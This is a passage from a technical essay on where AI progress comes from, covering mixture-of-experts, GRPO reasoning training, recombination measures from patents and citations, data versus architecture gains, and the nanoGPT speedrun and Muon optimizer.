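Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixture-of-experts in 1991. In their design, several small networks learn to handle different kinds of input while a gating network learns which to rely on. Their training rule compared every expert's output on every example, so each added expert required more computation. In early 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues made the modern, sparse version work at large scale, placing layers of up to thousands of experts between LSTM layers.

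A few months later, Shazeer co-wrote the transformer paper, which compares the transformer with the sparse LSTM. The sparse LSTM scored 26.0 BLEU on English-to-German translation, and the base transformer beat it with about a sixth of the training compute. Later developers moved the experts into the transformer, where they have provided one of the larger gains of recent years, though a developer choosing between the two designs in 2017 could reasonably have dropped them.

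"Enough compute to show that an old combination worked" mostly fits this architecture. Extra parameters add little to a small model with little data, so the benefit would have been hard to see in 1991. But the architecture saves compute by running only a few experts at a time, which the 1991 training rule didn't do and which was introduced later.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Prompting models to do this became common in 2022. Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

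The Chinese company DeepSeek combined the two in its R1 models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes the first, R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained its V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, without any human-written examples of reasoning. The reward depended on simple checks, such as whether the answer matched the known one, the code ran correctly or the output had the required format.

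The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), is a pared-down version of PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how well an answer will score, and it reinforces answers that beat the prediction. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, the value model is typically about as large as the language model itself and takes up a lot of memory and compute. GRPO drops it. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward takes the place of the prediction. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the score of answer i as

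A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, with a limit on the size of each update that comes from PPO. Subtracting an average is an old device too, since Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm from 1992 already allowed for a baseline of this kind.

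The formula also suggests why the combination worked when it did. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. If a model answers each question 16 times and has a 10 percent chance of being right on each try, about 81 percent of groups will contain at least one right answer. With a 0.1 percent chance, fewer than 2 percent will. The algorithm can therefore greatly improve a strong base model while barely improving a weak one, and a strong base model takes a lot of pretraining compute. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question than related methods, which takes additional compute.

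The pairing was not new either. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, a method that has a model write out its reasoning, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer and trains the model on them. So of the three advances, reasoning training is the clearest case of an old combination that needed a stronger model and more compute. But this conclusion is inferred from how the algorithm works, and a proper test would apply the same training to base models of very different strengths.

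R1-Zero reasoned well, but its outputs were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how R1 was trained to fix these problems, using familiar techniques in a new order. Training began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on selected outputs, and a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

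### The redescription objection

These histories may be weaker evidence than they seem, because any idea looks like a recombination if the parts are small enough. Multi-head attention is described above as a new part, but it consists of linear projections, attention and joining vectors end to end, all of which are older. Every program is a combination of the same few machine instructions. If "recombination" covers all of that, the term can't be used to distinguish one advance from another.

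Very broad parts cause the same trouble, as in the near-perfect split of machine-learning papers into themes, domains and methods. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation*, took those parts from the same papers they then split, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. They also gave a language model only a paper's parts and asked it to propose the title. It came close for only 16.4 percent of papers, even though sharing 30 percent of the words counted as close. Wording explains part of the failure, since a title can express the same idea in many ways. But Zhao and colleagues point out that two very different papers can have identical parts, so a list of parts can leave out much of what matters in a paper.

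The usual reply is to fix the list of parts before looking at the advance. A list of every technique named in machine-learning papers just before the transformer appeared would have included everything in the table above but not multi-head attention, which added 0.9 BLEU. By that standard, the transformer was a recombination with a modest new part, and nobody can change that conclusion afterwards by dividing multi-head attention into smaller pieces.

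A fixed list has its own weakness, because the verdict depends on the list's date. Attention was a known part in 2017 but would probably have been missing from a list made in 2013. If the transformer's advantage comes mainly from attention, some of the credit belongs to an idea from 2014 whose full value appeared only after years of work and much more compute. Recombination may explain the 2017 advance but still depend on a supply of new parts.

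### Patents and journals as lists of parts

Patent offices keep lists of this kind for their own purposes. US examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it novel, choosing from about 161,000. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, analysed the codes on US patents from 1790 to 2010. They found that 77 percent of patents combine at least two codes. Single-code patents made up nearly half of the total in the 19th century but only about 12 percent by the end of the period. The number of distinct combinations C grew in proportion to the number of patents P:

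ΔC = 0.6 ΔP

About 60 percent of new patents introduced a new combination, and the other 40 percent reused an existing one. The introduction of new codes slowed sharply after about 1870. Youn and colleagues conclude that combining existing technologies drives invention almost entirely.

The conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Examiners decide when an invention needs a new code, and they also apply new codes to older patents, so the list is independent of the inventors but not fixed. About 150,000 codes were already in use by the late 19th century, which leaves only about 11,000 for everything since, including electronics, computing and genetic engineering. This suggests that many codes are broad enough to cover a new idea without showing that it is new. The patent on recombinant DNA, which almost everyone would call a breakthrough, looks like a fairly narrow combination by this measure,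 because 20 of its 24 codes belong to a single class.

Studies of scientific papers often use the journals in a paper's reference list as the parts. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, did this for 17.9 million papers. They counted how often papers cited each pair of journals together and compared that with what chance would produce, which they estimated by shuffling the citations between papers while keeping each paper's totals the same. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Life Sciences* much less often than chance would predict, which makes the pair atypical.

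Each paper got two scores. The score of its median pair measured how conventional the paper was overall, and the score of the pair at its 10th percentile showed whether it contained unusual pairings. A "hit" was a paper among the 5 percent most cited after eight years.

| Overall | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | 9.11 hits per 100 papers | 5.82 |
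| Less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful mix was a very conventional base with a few unusual pairs. The transformer roughly fits this description, but the score measures where a paper's references came from, which is only loosely related to what its method contains. The result also depends on what counts as success. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) finds that papers are most likely to disrupt their field, rather than consolidate it, when they are highly atypical throughout.

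Neither result can show that progress comes from recombination, because the method assumes it. This tradition defines novelty as an unusual combination of earlier knowledge, as *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) explains. A paper with an unprecedented idea and an ordinary reference list would count as conventional. Patent codes are better in this respect, since a new code can at least record a new part.

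### The same measures applied to machine learning

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, applied the journal measure to AI conference papers. By 2020 the median paper from a purely academic team was 2.8 times as atypical as the median paper from a purely industrial one. But industrial papers were more likely to be highly cited, and in a sample of notable models, industry produced 25 state-of-the-art systems in 2022 and academia produced 2. Liang and colleagues say it is unusual for high novelty to go with low impact, and suspect that industry's advantage comes from data, computing power and people. If they are right, the results favour search rather than unusual combinations as an explanation of progress, although companies differ from universities in many other ways.

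The measure suits machine learning poorly in any case. Their examples of highly atypical papers join distant fields, such as Bayesian statistics and radiology, while their example of a highly cited one is the paper that introduced Adam. Joining attention to residual connections would hardly count as atypical, because both come from conferences that machine-learning researchers routinely cite together. *Backronym* (2019), a short note on a hand-made graph of methods and their components, says that citations are a poor guide to which methods an architecture uses.

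Lists of named techniques come closer to what is needed. In *Revealing the Technology Development of Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Zhang and Wang (2026) used a trained model to extract 37,624 entries, covering methods, datasets, metrics and tools, from papers at three leading language-processing conferences between 2000 and 2022. In every year from 2001 on, more than 86 percent of papers contained at least one new entry.

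This result is almost the opposite of the near-perfect score that Zhao and colleagues got with their broad categories, even though the fields studied overlap. Most of the difference comes from the size of the parts. Any technique with a new name gets a new entry, so BERT, a language model from 2018, counts as new although it is built from transformer layers. A technique borrowed from another field also counts as new the first time it appears in language processing. And a paper that only uses a new technique seems to count as much as the one that introduced it. Fixing the list of parts in advance prevents cheating, but it doesn't settle how small the parts should be. In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) compare deep learning to biological evolution and concede that nobody has yet identified deep learning's "genes", the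 units that one generation of algorithms passes to the next.

Another approach is to use researchers' own descriptions of what they combined. Sternlicht and Hope extracted 28,164 descriptions of recombination from the abstracts of AI papers from 2019 to 2024, with an estimated accuracy of about 80 percent. Of these, 18,586 describe blending two concepts, and only 9.6 percent of the blends cross disciplines. In the rest, one idea inspired another, and 54.1 percent of those cross disciplines. The collection can't show what share of progress comes from recombination, because it includes only papers that describe it. But it suggests that when AI researchers combine working techniques, they mostly take them from their own field, as the designers of the transformer did.

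Kaznatcheev and Kording offer a reason why such techniques are easy to combine. In many kinds of engineering, changing one part means redesigning the parts around it by hand. In deep learning, software computes the gradients for a new arrangement automatically and training adjusts all the weights to suit it, so a researcher can try a new combination without first working out how its parts should fit together. However, the ablations of the modern transformer show that a part which runs in a new design may still add little to it.

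## Training data against model design, 2019 to 2025

The techniques covered so far all changed a model's design or its training algorithm. Developers also changed the text they trained on, which Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction covers only through a factor of 3 taken from the literature. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared data and design in the same experiment.

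For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a published model recipe and a public dataset, then trained small models using combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model with a newer optimizer, position encoding, normalization, activation function and initialization. The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web and keeps the pages that a trained classifier predicts will help a model.

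Validation loss would have favored models whose training data resembled the validation text, so Patel and Han used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data raised performance as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute would have, and six years of improvements in recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

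They summarize this as 3.24 times more gain from data. Measured by logarithms, though, data supplied only about twice as much as recipes.

### A missing factor of three

Patel and Han also did one training run for each combination of dataset and recipe, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A statistical model in which each dataset and each recipe adds a fixed number of points explains 88 percent of the variance in the scores. They conclude that improvements from datasets and recipes are mostly independent.

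The yearly rates don't fit that conclusion so easily. Data improved efficiency 1.51-fold a year and recipes 1.24-fold, but the two together improved it only 1.57-fold. Over six years, that combined rate compounds to about 15-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44-fold.

Effects that add up in points multiply in compute only under a further condition. Suppose the score is

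S = k ln C + d + m

where C is compute, d is the contribution of the dataset and m that of the recipe. The old version then needs e^((d+m)/k) times as much compute to catch up, which is the product of the two separate gains. But this assumes that extra compute is worth the same number of points, k, on every dataset. If ten times the compute adds 4 points on old data, a recipe worth 3 points gives a gain of 10^(3/4), or 5.6-fold. If it adds 6 points on better data, the same 3 points are worth only 3.2-fold.

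The 88 percent leaves more room for interaction than it seems to. Suppose a grid has only the oldest and newest versions, and new data alone gives a 12-fold gain, a new recipe alone 3.7-fold and both together 15-fold. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an additive model still explains 94 percent of the variance in this grid, even though it is wrong about the combined gain by a factor of three, because the difference between old and new data accounts for most of the variance. The two results are therefore compatible, but "mostly independent" is too strong. Noise could also account for some of the gap.

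If both separate gains start from the 2019 versions, the shortfall suggests that they overlap and that cleaner data leaves less for a better recipe to fix. The credit each receives then depends on which is counted first. Counting data first gives it a 12-fold gain and recipes a further 1.25-fold, while counting recipes first gives them 3.7-fold and data about 4-fold. Data therefore accounts for 52 to 92 percent of the log gain.

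### The case for data progress

The experiment closely resembles one that Beren Millidge (2025) had proposed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and a remainder they call algorithmic. Millidge argues that most of this remainder, at least in recent years, comes from better data.

Millidge's main example compares two open models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025. Their architecture and training setup are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, because Qwen3's training prepared it for the kind of test it would face. Llama 2 may well be better at recalling obscure forum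 posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that. He also cites spending on data labelling, where two companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge based this view on experience and called it "theoretically just vibes". He made exceptions for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, though he thought both depended heavily on their datasets. He also saw signs in 2025 that changes to architectures and optimizers were starting to matter more.

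The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 is inconclusive because Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better targeted, and training a model of the same size on more tokens takes more compute. Patel and Han avoided that problem by holding compute constant. Their result supports Millidge's conclusion, but on different grounds from his point about spending. The best-known improvements in their datasets came from programs that filter public web text, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of paying experts to write examples.

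It also provides little information about distillation, which Anson Ho, in his review for Epoch AI, considers the strongest part of the case for data. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. But some estimates that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very fast progress, and Ho is not convinced that these two factors are enough to explain it.

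### Better for which test?

The compute gain from a dataset depends heavily on the benchmark used to measure it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method called BETR, which ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains on the top tenth. Scaling curves from more than 500 models imply that training on unfiltered data would take 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same performance, averaged over ten benchmarks. The gain was 10.4-fold for the science questions in ARC-Easy and 1.8-fold for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

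In the same study, with a 7-billion-parameter model, BETR scored 66.5 on the ten benchmarks it targeted, against 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline, a leading filtered dataset. On 39 other benchmarks it did worse, scoring 44.2 against DCLM-Baseline's 46.3. When BETR targeted those 39 instead, it did slightly better than DCLM-Baseline on both sets, so some of the gain from selection extends to benchmarks it did not target. Still, the 12.0-fold figure was measured on ten easy benchmarks and could be very different on another ten.

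Loss can even worsen as benchmark scores improve. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied filters that use a classifier trained to distinguish a small, high-quality collection from ordinary web text. Stricter filtering generally raised a model's score on ARC-Easy but often worsened its loss on the high-quality collection, sometimes beyond that of a model trained on unfiltered text. The classifier favours pages that differ from ordinary web text, even if they don't resemble the high-quality collection.

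This partly explains why data looks so important here and so minor in the accounting for 2012 to 2023. That accounting is an attempt to explain a trend in loss on fixed collections of text, and a filter that helps a model answer exam questions may not reduce that loss at all.

### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the subject into finer categories. He gives numbers for only some of them and calls himself "not remotely an expert" on the topic.

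| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture-of-experts, optimizers, activation functions | Probably under 10× since 2018, beyond the transformer and Chinchilla's rule |
| Longer context windows | Attention variants that need less memory | Important, but no figure |
| Optimization for particular hardware | Faster attention code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, 3× months later |
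| Data | Expert examples, synthetic text, distillation, filtering | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes not measurable as efficiency | Training on human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | None |

A gain of under 10-fold since 2018 is about 30 percent a year, far below the usual estimates of algorithmic progress. Byrnes thinks hardware-specific work makes up some of the difference, but that work can only gain so much, since a chip can't run above 100 percent of its capacity. Its gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, falls to 40 percent because of the extra communication between them, and then gets back to 60 percent through better engineering. The engineers have achieved a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who also counts all the new chips as growth in compute has already included it. Byrnes suspects that such double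 counting contributes to Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year.

To check his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open project for training a chatbot. It matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, for $73 of computing, or three hours on a machine with eight graphics chips. Karpathy puts GPT-2's training cost in 2019 at about $43,000. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving like this:

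6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimization) × 8 (data) = 600

He says only what the split "might be" and that he did not check it in detail. The factors are guesses chosen to fit a known total, so they show only that his account is possible. Patel and Han's measurements, which came seven months later, are fairly close to his guesses, at 12.0 for data (he guessed 8) and 3.7 for recipes (he guessed 5). But the two comparisons have similar starting points, since GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, and both use benchmarks that favor the knowledge nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages.

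Byrnes originally estimated the gain from the core learning algorithm at 3- to 5-fold, then raised the estimate after readers objected. One reader argued in a comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, that the Muon optimizer alone gives about a 2-fold gain. The comment also cites a gain of more than 10-fold on the HellaSwag benchmark without distillation or synthetic data. Better data filtering could still have contributed to that gain, so the figure doesn't show how much came from data and how much from model design.

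### Small models and large ones

Patel and Han's largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, is about a fifty-millionth of what the biggest pretraining runs use. Under Chinchilla's rule, it would be enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even the small 2019 dataset holds more text than that. At this scale, the experiment can show the benefit of newer datasets being cleaner, but hardly the benefit of their being bigger, which matters a great deal to a developer who needs trillions of tokens.

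The gain from cleaner data may shrink as models grow, because larger models may have more capacity to spare for low-quality text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and five filtered versions of it. They let each model pass over its data many times and recorded the best loss it reached. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. Large models even benefited from extra web pages with their words shuffled.

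Filtering fails here because it leaves too little text. The strictest filter kept 2.1 percent of the sample, and a model that repeats so little data many times eventually stops improving. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter becomes the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their biggest sample, which was 10 billion tokens. They expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is scarce.

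At budgets in between, the best filter loosens as the budget grows. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a developer should keep the top 3 percent of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 30 percent at 10²³. BETR still outperformed existing filters at every budget up to 10²² FLOP, a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget. The benefit of good selection probably fades eventually, but it lasts well beyond the scale of their experiment.

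Small runs are likely to undervalue model design too. Millidge (2026), in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, argues that such work mainly serves to remove obstacles to scaling. One example is QK norm, which rescales the query and key vectors before attention compares them. Without it, attention scores can grow during training until the run becomes unstable. QK norm hardly changes the loss of a small model but is vital for a large one. Another example is grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a model must read for each token it generates. Millidge credits it and related methods with extending context windows from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands, a gain that barely shows up in a count of training FLOP.

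Patel and Han accept this point, citing Millidge. If an old recipe breaks down above a certain size, no amount of extra compute lets it match a new one. Their 3.7-fold gain is a fair measure of how much six years of new recipes improved small models, but probably a serious underestimate for large ones.

The balance may also have changed since 2025. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same held-out text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. More compute, better data and better design could each have contributed to the acceleration, and the published losses alone can't show which did.

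### Data work as search

Much data work is trial and error guided by benchmark scores. DataComp-LM needed examples of good text to train the classifier for its DCLM-Baseline dataset. It tested hand-picked candidates against benchmarks and settled on a mixture of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of instructions for chatbots.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* used BETR to select web text resembling various respected sources and trained a model on each selection.

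| Text that the selection resembled | Average score on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GitHub | 52.3 |
| arXiv papers | 52.6 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| No selection | 56.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline's mixture | 60.2 |
| A set of mathematics problems | 60.4 |

Selecting for scientific papers did worse than not selecting, and selecting for Wikipedia made no difference. Intuition is a poor guide here, so progress depends on running experiments. The techniques are mostly familiar, such as removing duplicates and training simple text classifiers, so the candidates to test come from recombination. There is a stronger case that synthetic data involves new ideas, but Patel and Han did not study it. They warn that researchers can only curate a fixed stock of text so far, and that this source of progress will stall if synthetic data can't extend the stock.

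Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, argues that progress in pretraining data might speed up a lot once AI systems do the research. Many past improvements look like changes that these systems could test simply by training models on different data and comparing the results. But a filter that performs best in a small test can be too strict for a large run. Researchers can correct for this if the best threshold changes as regularly with compute as the BETR results suggest, but they need runs at several scales to find the pattern.

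Early attempts to automate the work support Greenblatt's point up to a limit. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that inspects samples of web text, writes cleaning rules for each category of page and revises them based on the results. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of the cleaned text averaged 44.13 on 18 benchmarks. That was 3.96 points higher than with the raw data, and higher than with the human-designed datasets DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Ultra-FineWeb. Checking even one candidate at that scale takes a lot of compute, about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP per training run.

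*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on a related task, choosing examples to teach a model to follow instructions about images. The agents matched strong published methods within ten rounds. But they mostly adjusted the settings of their initial approach, even with strategy guides and references to the literature. They explored more widely only when the setup required them to cite, implement and adapt an earlier method in every round. Under that rule, an agent put together a selection policy that beat strong published methods with a tenth of their data.

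## The nanoGPT speedrun: a public record of small improvements

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. All entrants use the same hardware and training text, so a record can't come from better data or more chips. Each record comes with a short description and usually a log of the run, so anyone can see what changed and roughly how much time it saved.

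The contest's code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), sets out the rules. Entrants have eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach an average validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They can change almost anything about the model and the training algorithm. Results vary from run to run, so they must submit enough runs to show at the 1 percent significance level that their average meets the target. The baseline, Andrej Karpathy's 124-million-parameter copy of the smallest GPT-2, took 45 minutes to train in May 2024.

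| Date | Record | Time | Speedup over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Baseline | 45 min | 1× |
| October 2024 | 7th | 12.0 min | 3.8× |
| January 2025 | 20th | 2.99 min | 15× |
| October 2025 | 41st | 2.35 min | 19× |
| March 2026 | 77th | 1.43 min | 31× |
| May 2026 | 81st | 81.8 s | 33× |
| October 2026 | Before Brunborg's entry | 39.9 s | 68× |
| October 2026 | Brunborg's entry | 6.7 s | 403× |

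METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. The time for May comes from *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of one record attempt. Yiping Wang (2026) reports on Backlist that an automated system from the company Recursive reached 77.3 seconds in June. The last two times come from Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026).

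A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year, much faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress. But the baseline was a 2019 design, and entrants could use everything researchers had published since. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay by a co-author of Gundlach and colleagues' study, spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year.

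### What the records changed

The records fall into four kinds, depending on what changed and where it came from.

| Kind | Rule | Example | Time before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported technique | Researchers had published it elsewhere | A newer activation function and QK norm, with two smaller changes | 22.3 → 15.2 min |
| New technique | It first appeared in the contest | The Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 min |
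| Tuning | Only a numerical setting changed | A lower cap on the model's output scores | 3.57 → 3.40 min |
| Systems work | The same calculation ran faster | Dividing Muon's extra work among the chips | 15.2 → 13.1 min |

METR used an AI coding tool to review the code for every record and sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. It counted a record as imported if it applied a published technique or library directly, adapted if it changed existing work significantly, and invented if the core idea came from the contest. Many records bundle several changes, so the boundaries between these categories are rough. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, inventions supplied about 14 percent of the total gain.

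Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while about a third of the later records were inventions. Inventions had become more common but not more productive. Muon alone accounts for a speedup of 1.26 times, and some 19 later inventions together account for about 1.27 times, or 1.3 percent each. The average for all records in the later period was also 1.3 percent, so by then an entrant with a new idea could expect to gain no more than one who rewrote some code.

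The share of the speedup that came from systems work is less certain. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for 16 improvements from 2025, in which changes to the model or its training saved a total of 19 seconds and systems work saved 9. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a much smaller role for systems work, attributing nearly all the speedup to doing less arithmetic and only a factor of 1.1 to doing the arithmetic faster.

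That factor is a net figure, so it can seem too low given that three early records that changed only code or number formats gave a combined gain of 1.33. Muon initially added overhead, for example, and spreading that overhead across the chips partly offset the earlier slowdown. The essay's counts of arithmetic are also estimates that AI models made from the logs.

### Muon

The standard optimizer, AdamW, sets the step size for each parameter separately. Muon treats each weight matrix in the network's hidden layers as a whole. It first averages recent gradients into a matrix M, which has a decomposition

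M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the update would act in each direction. Muon uses UVᵀ as its update, which makes all the strengths equal. A few dominant directions then can't drown out the rest.

An exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates it. It scales M down to get a matrix X, then applies this formula five times:

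X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each round replaces every singular value s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Starting values of 0.01 and 0.1 both end up close to 0.7, so a tenfold difference in strength almost disappears. The formula pushes values into a range of about 0.68 to 1.13 instead of exactly to 1. Contest founder Keller Jordan and his collaborators found that this inexactness hardly mattered and that allowing it reduced the number of rounds needed.

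Much of Muon came from earlier work, although METR classifies it as an invention and a breakthrough. An older optimizer, Shampoo, yields exactly UVᵀ if it keeps no memory of past gradients. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed this out in a 2024 draft they shared with Jordan, and suggested computing UVᵀ with this type of iteration, which dates to 1933. Jordan and his collaborators worked out the coefficients, the low-precision arithmetic and where to apply momentum by experiment, largely in a similar contest for image recognition. If the test is whether the decisive part existed before, Muon looks more like a recombination improved by search than a new idea.

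### Skip connections and paired heads

Record 11 adapted an idea from U-Net, a 2015 design for image analysis. A U-Net passes the outputs of its early layers directly to matching later layers, so detail from the input can bypass the layers in between. The speedrun version similarly links the first half of the transformer to the second, pairing the first layer with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Training time fell from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes, or about 8 percent. The same record also doubled the learning rate, so the connections may account for only part of the speedup. METR counts the record as adapted.

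Paired-head attention, from record 58 in January 2026, is harder to trace to earlier work, and METR found no clear precedent for it. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head compares its own queries with its own keys. Paired-head attention interleaves the queries, keys and values of two heads into one sequence twice as long, so each query can also use the other head's keys and values. It is probably the best candidate for a new idea among these three, although it rearranges existing parts of a transformer. It was one of 36 consecutive records with an average gain of 1.4 percent each.

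### How uneven the gains are

Up to March 2026, the 76 improvements on the baseline averaged about 4.6 percent each. Muon's share of the log gain was

ln(31.4/24.9) / ln(45/1.43) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percent. The average hides a sharp decline, from 15 percent for the first 19 improvements to 1.3 percent for the rest. Five early records supplied almost half of the log gain. Besides Muon, they were the first round of tuning, the modernized architecture in the table above, a set of extra skip connections, and a switch to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that computes attention efficiently over long texts.

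Muon's 7 percent also depends on when it arrived. A newer track of the contest fixes the model and data and counts only training steps. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AdamW needs 5,625 steps on this track and a tuned Muon needs 3,325. That 1.69-fold gain would be 15 percent of the log total. The AdamW figure comes from a single run and may be improvable, but the difference between 7 and 15 percent fits the earlier finding that a component's value depends on the design around it.

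Then, in October 2026, a single improvement by Herman Brunborg made training six times as fast. His method retrieves information about n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, and gives it to the model as hints. The speedup was larger than that from all earlier improvements since the start of 2025 combined, and it accounts for 30 percent of the total speedup since the baseline, measured on a log scale.

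The parts of this method are old. Language models were predicting words from n-gram counts decades before transformers, and record 62 had already added learned vectors for pairs of tokens. So the largest step in the contest's history appears to be a recombination. It came after nearly two years in which most records gained a percent or two, so those small steps were not a sign that the large gains were used up. The method's value for larger models is less clear, since they have enough capacity and training text to learn common short sequences without this help.

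### Do the gains last at scale?

A 2021 study gives some reason for doubt. Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google re-implemented many published transformer modifications in one codebase and found that most didn't meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did either were minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase.

The speedrun's methods have done better than that, at least over a modest range of sizes. In January 2025 Jordan applied them to a model of 350 million parameters and cut its training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup, compared with 15-fold on the small model at the time. An earlier version, about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline on the small model, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to GPT-2's level on one benchmark for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold gain. Jordan expects some of the methods not to scale, particularly those that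 impose extra structure on the network, such as capping the output scores.

Muon has spread furthest beyond the speedrun. Developers used variants of it to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, and PyTorch now includes it among its standard optimizers. This adoption shows that developers find Muon useful, but it doesn't show how much compute Muon saves.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tried to measure that. They compared eleven optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each separately, one setting at a time. They measured each optimizer's speedup over AdamW in training tokens. Many earlier claims of a twofold speedup relied on a weak baseline. In one widely copied recipe, a better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the speedup from Muon and similar optimizers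 fell from about 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. From fitted curves, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

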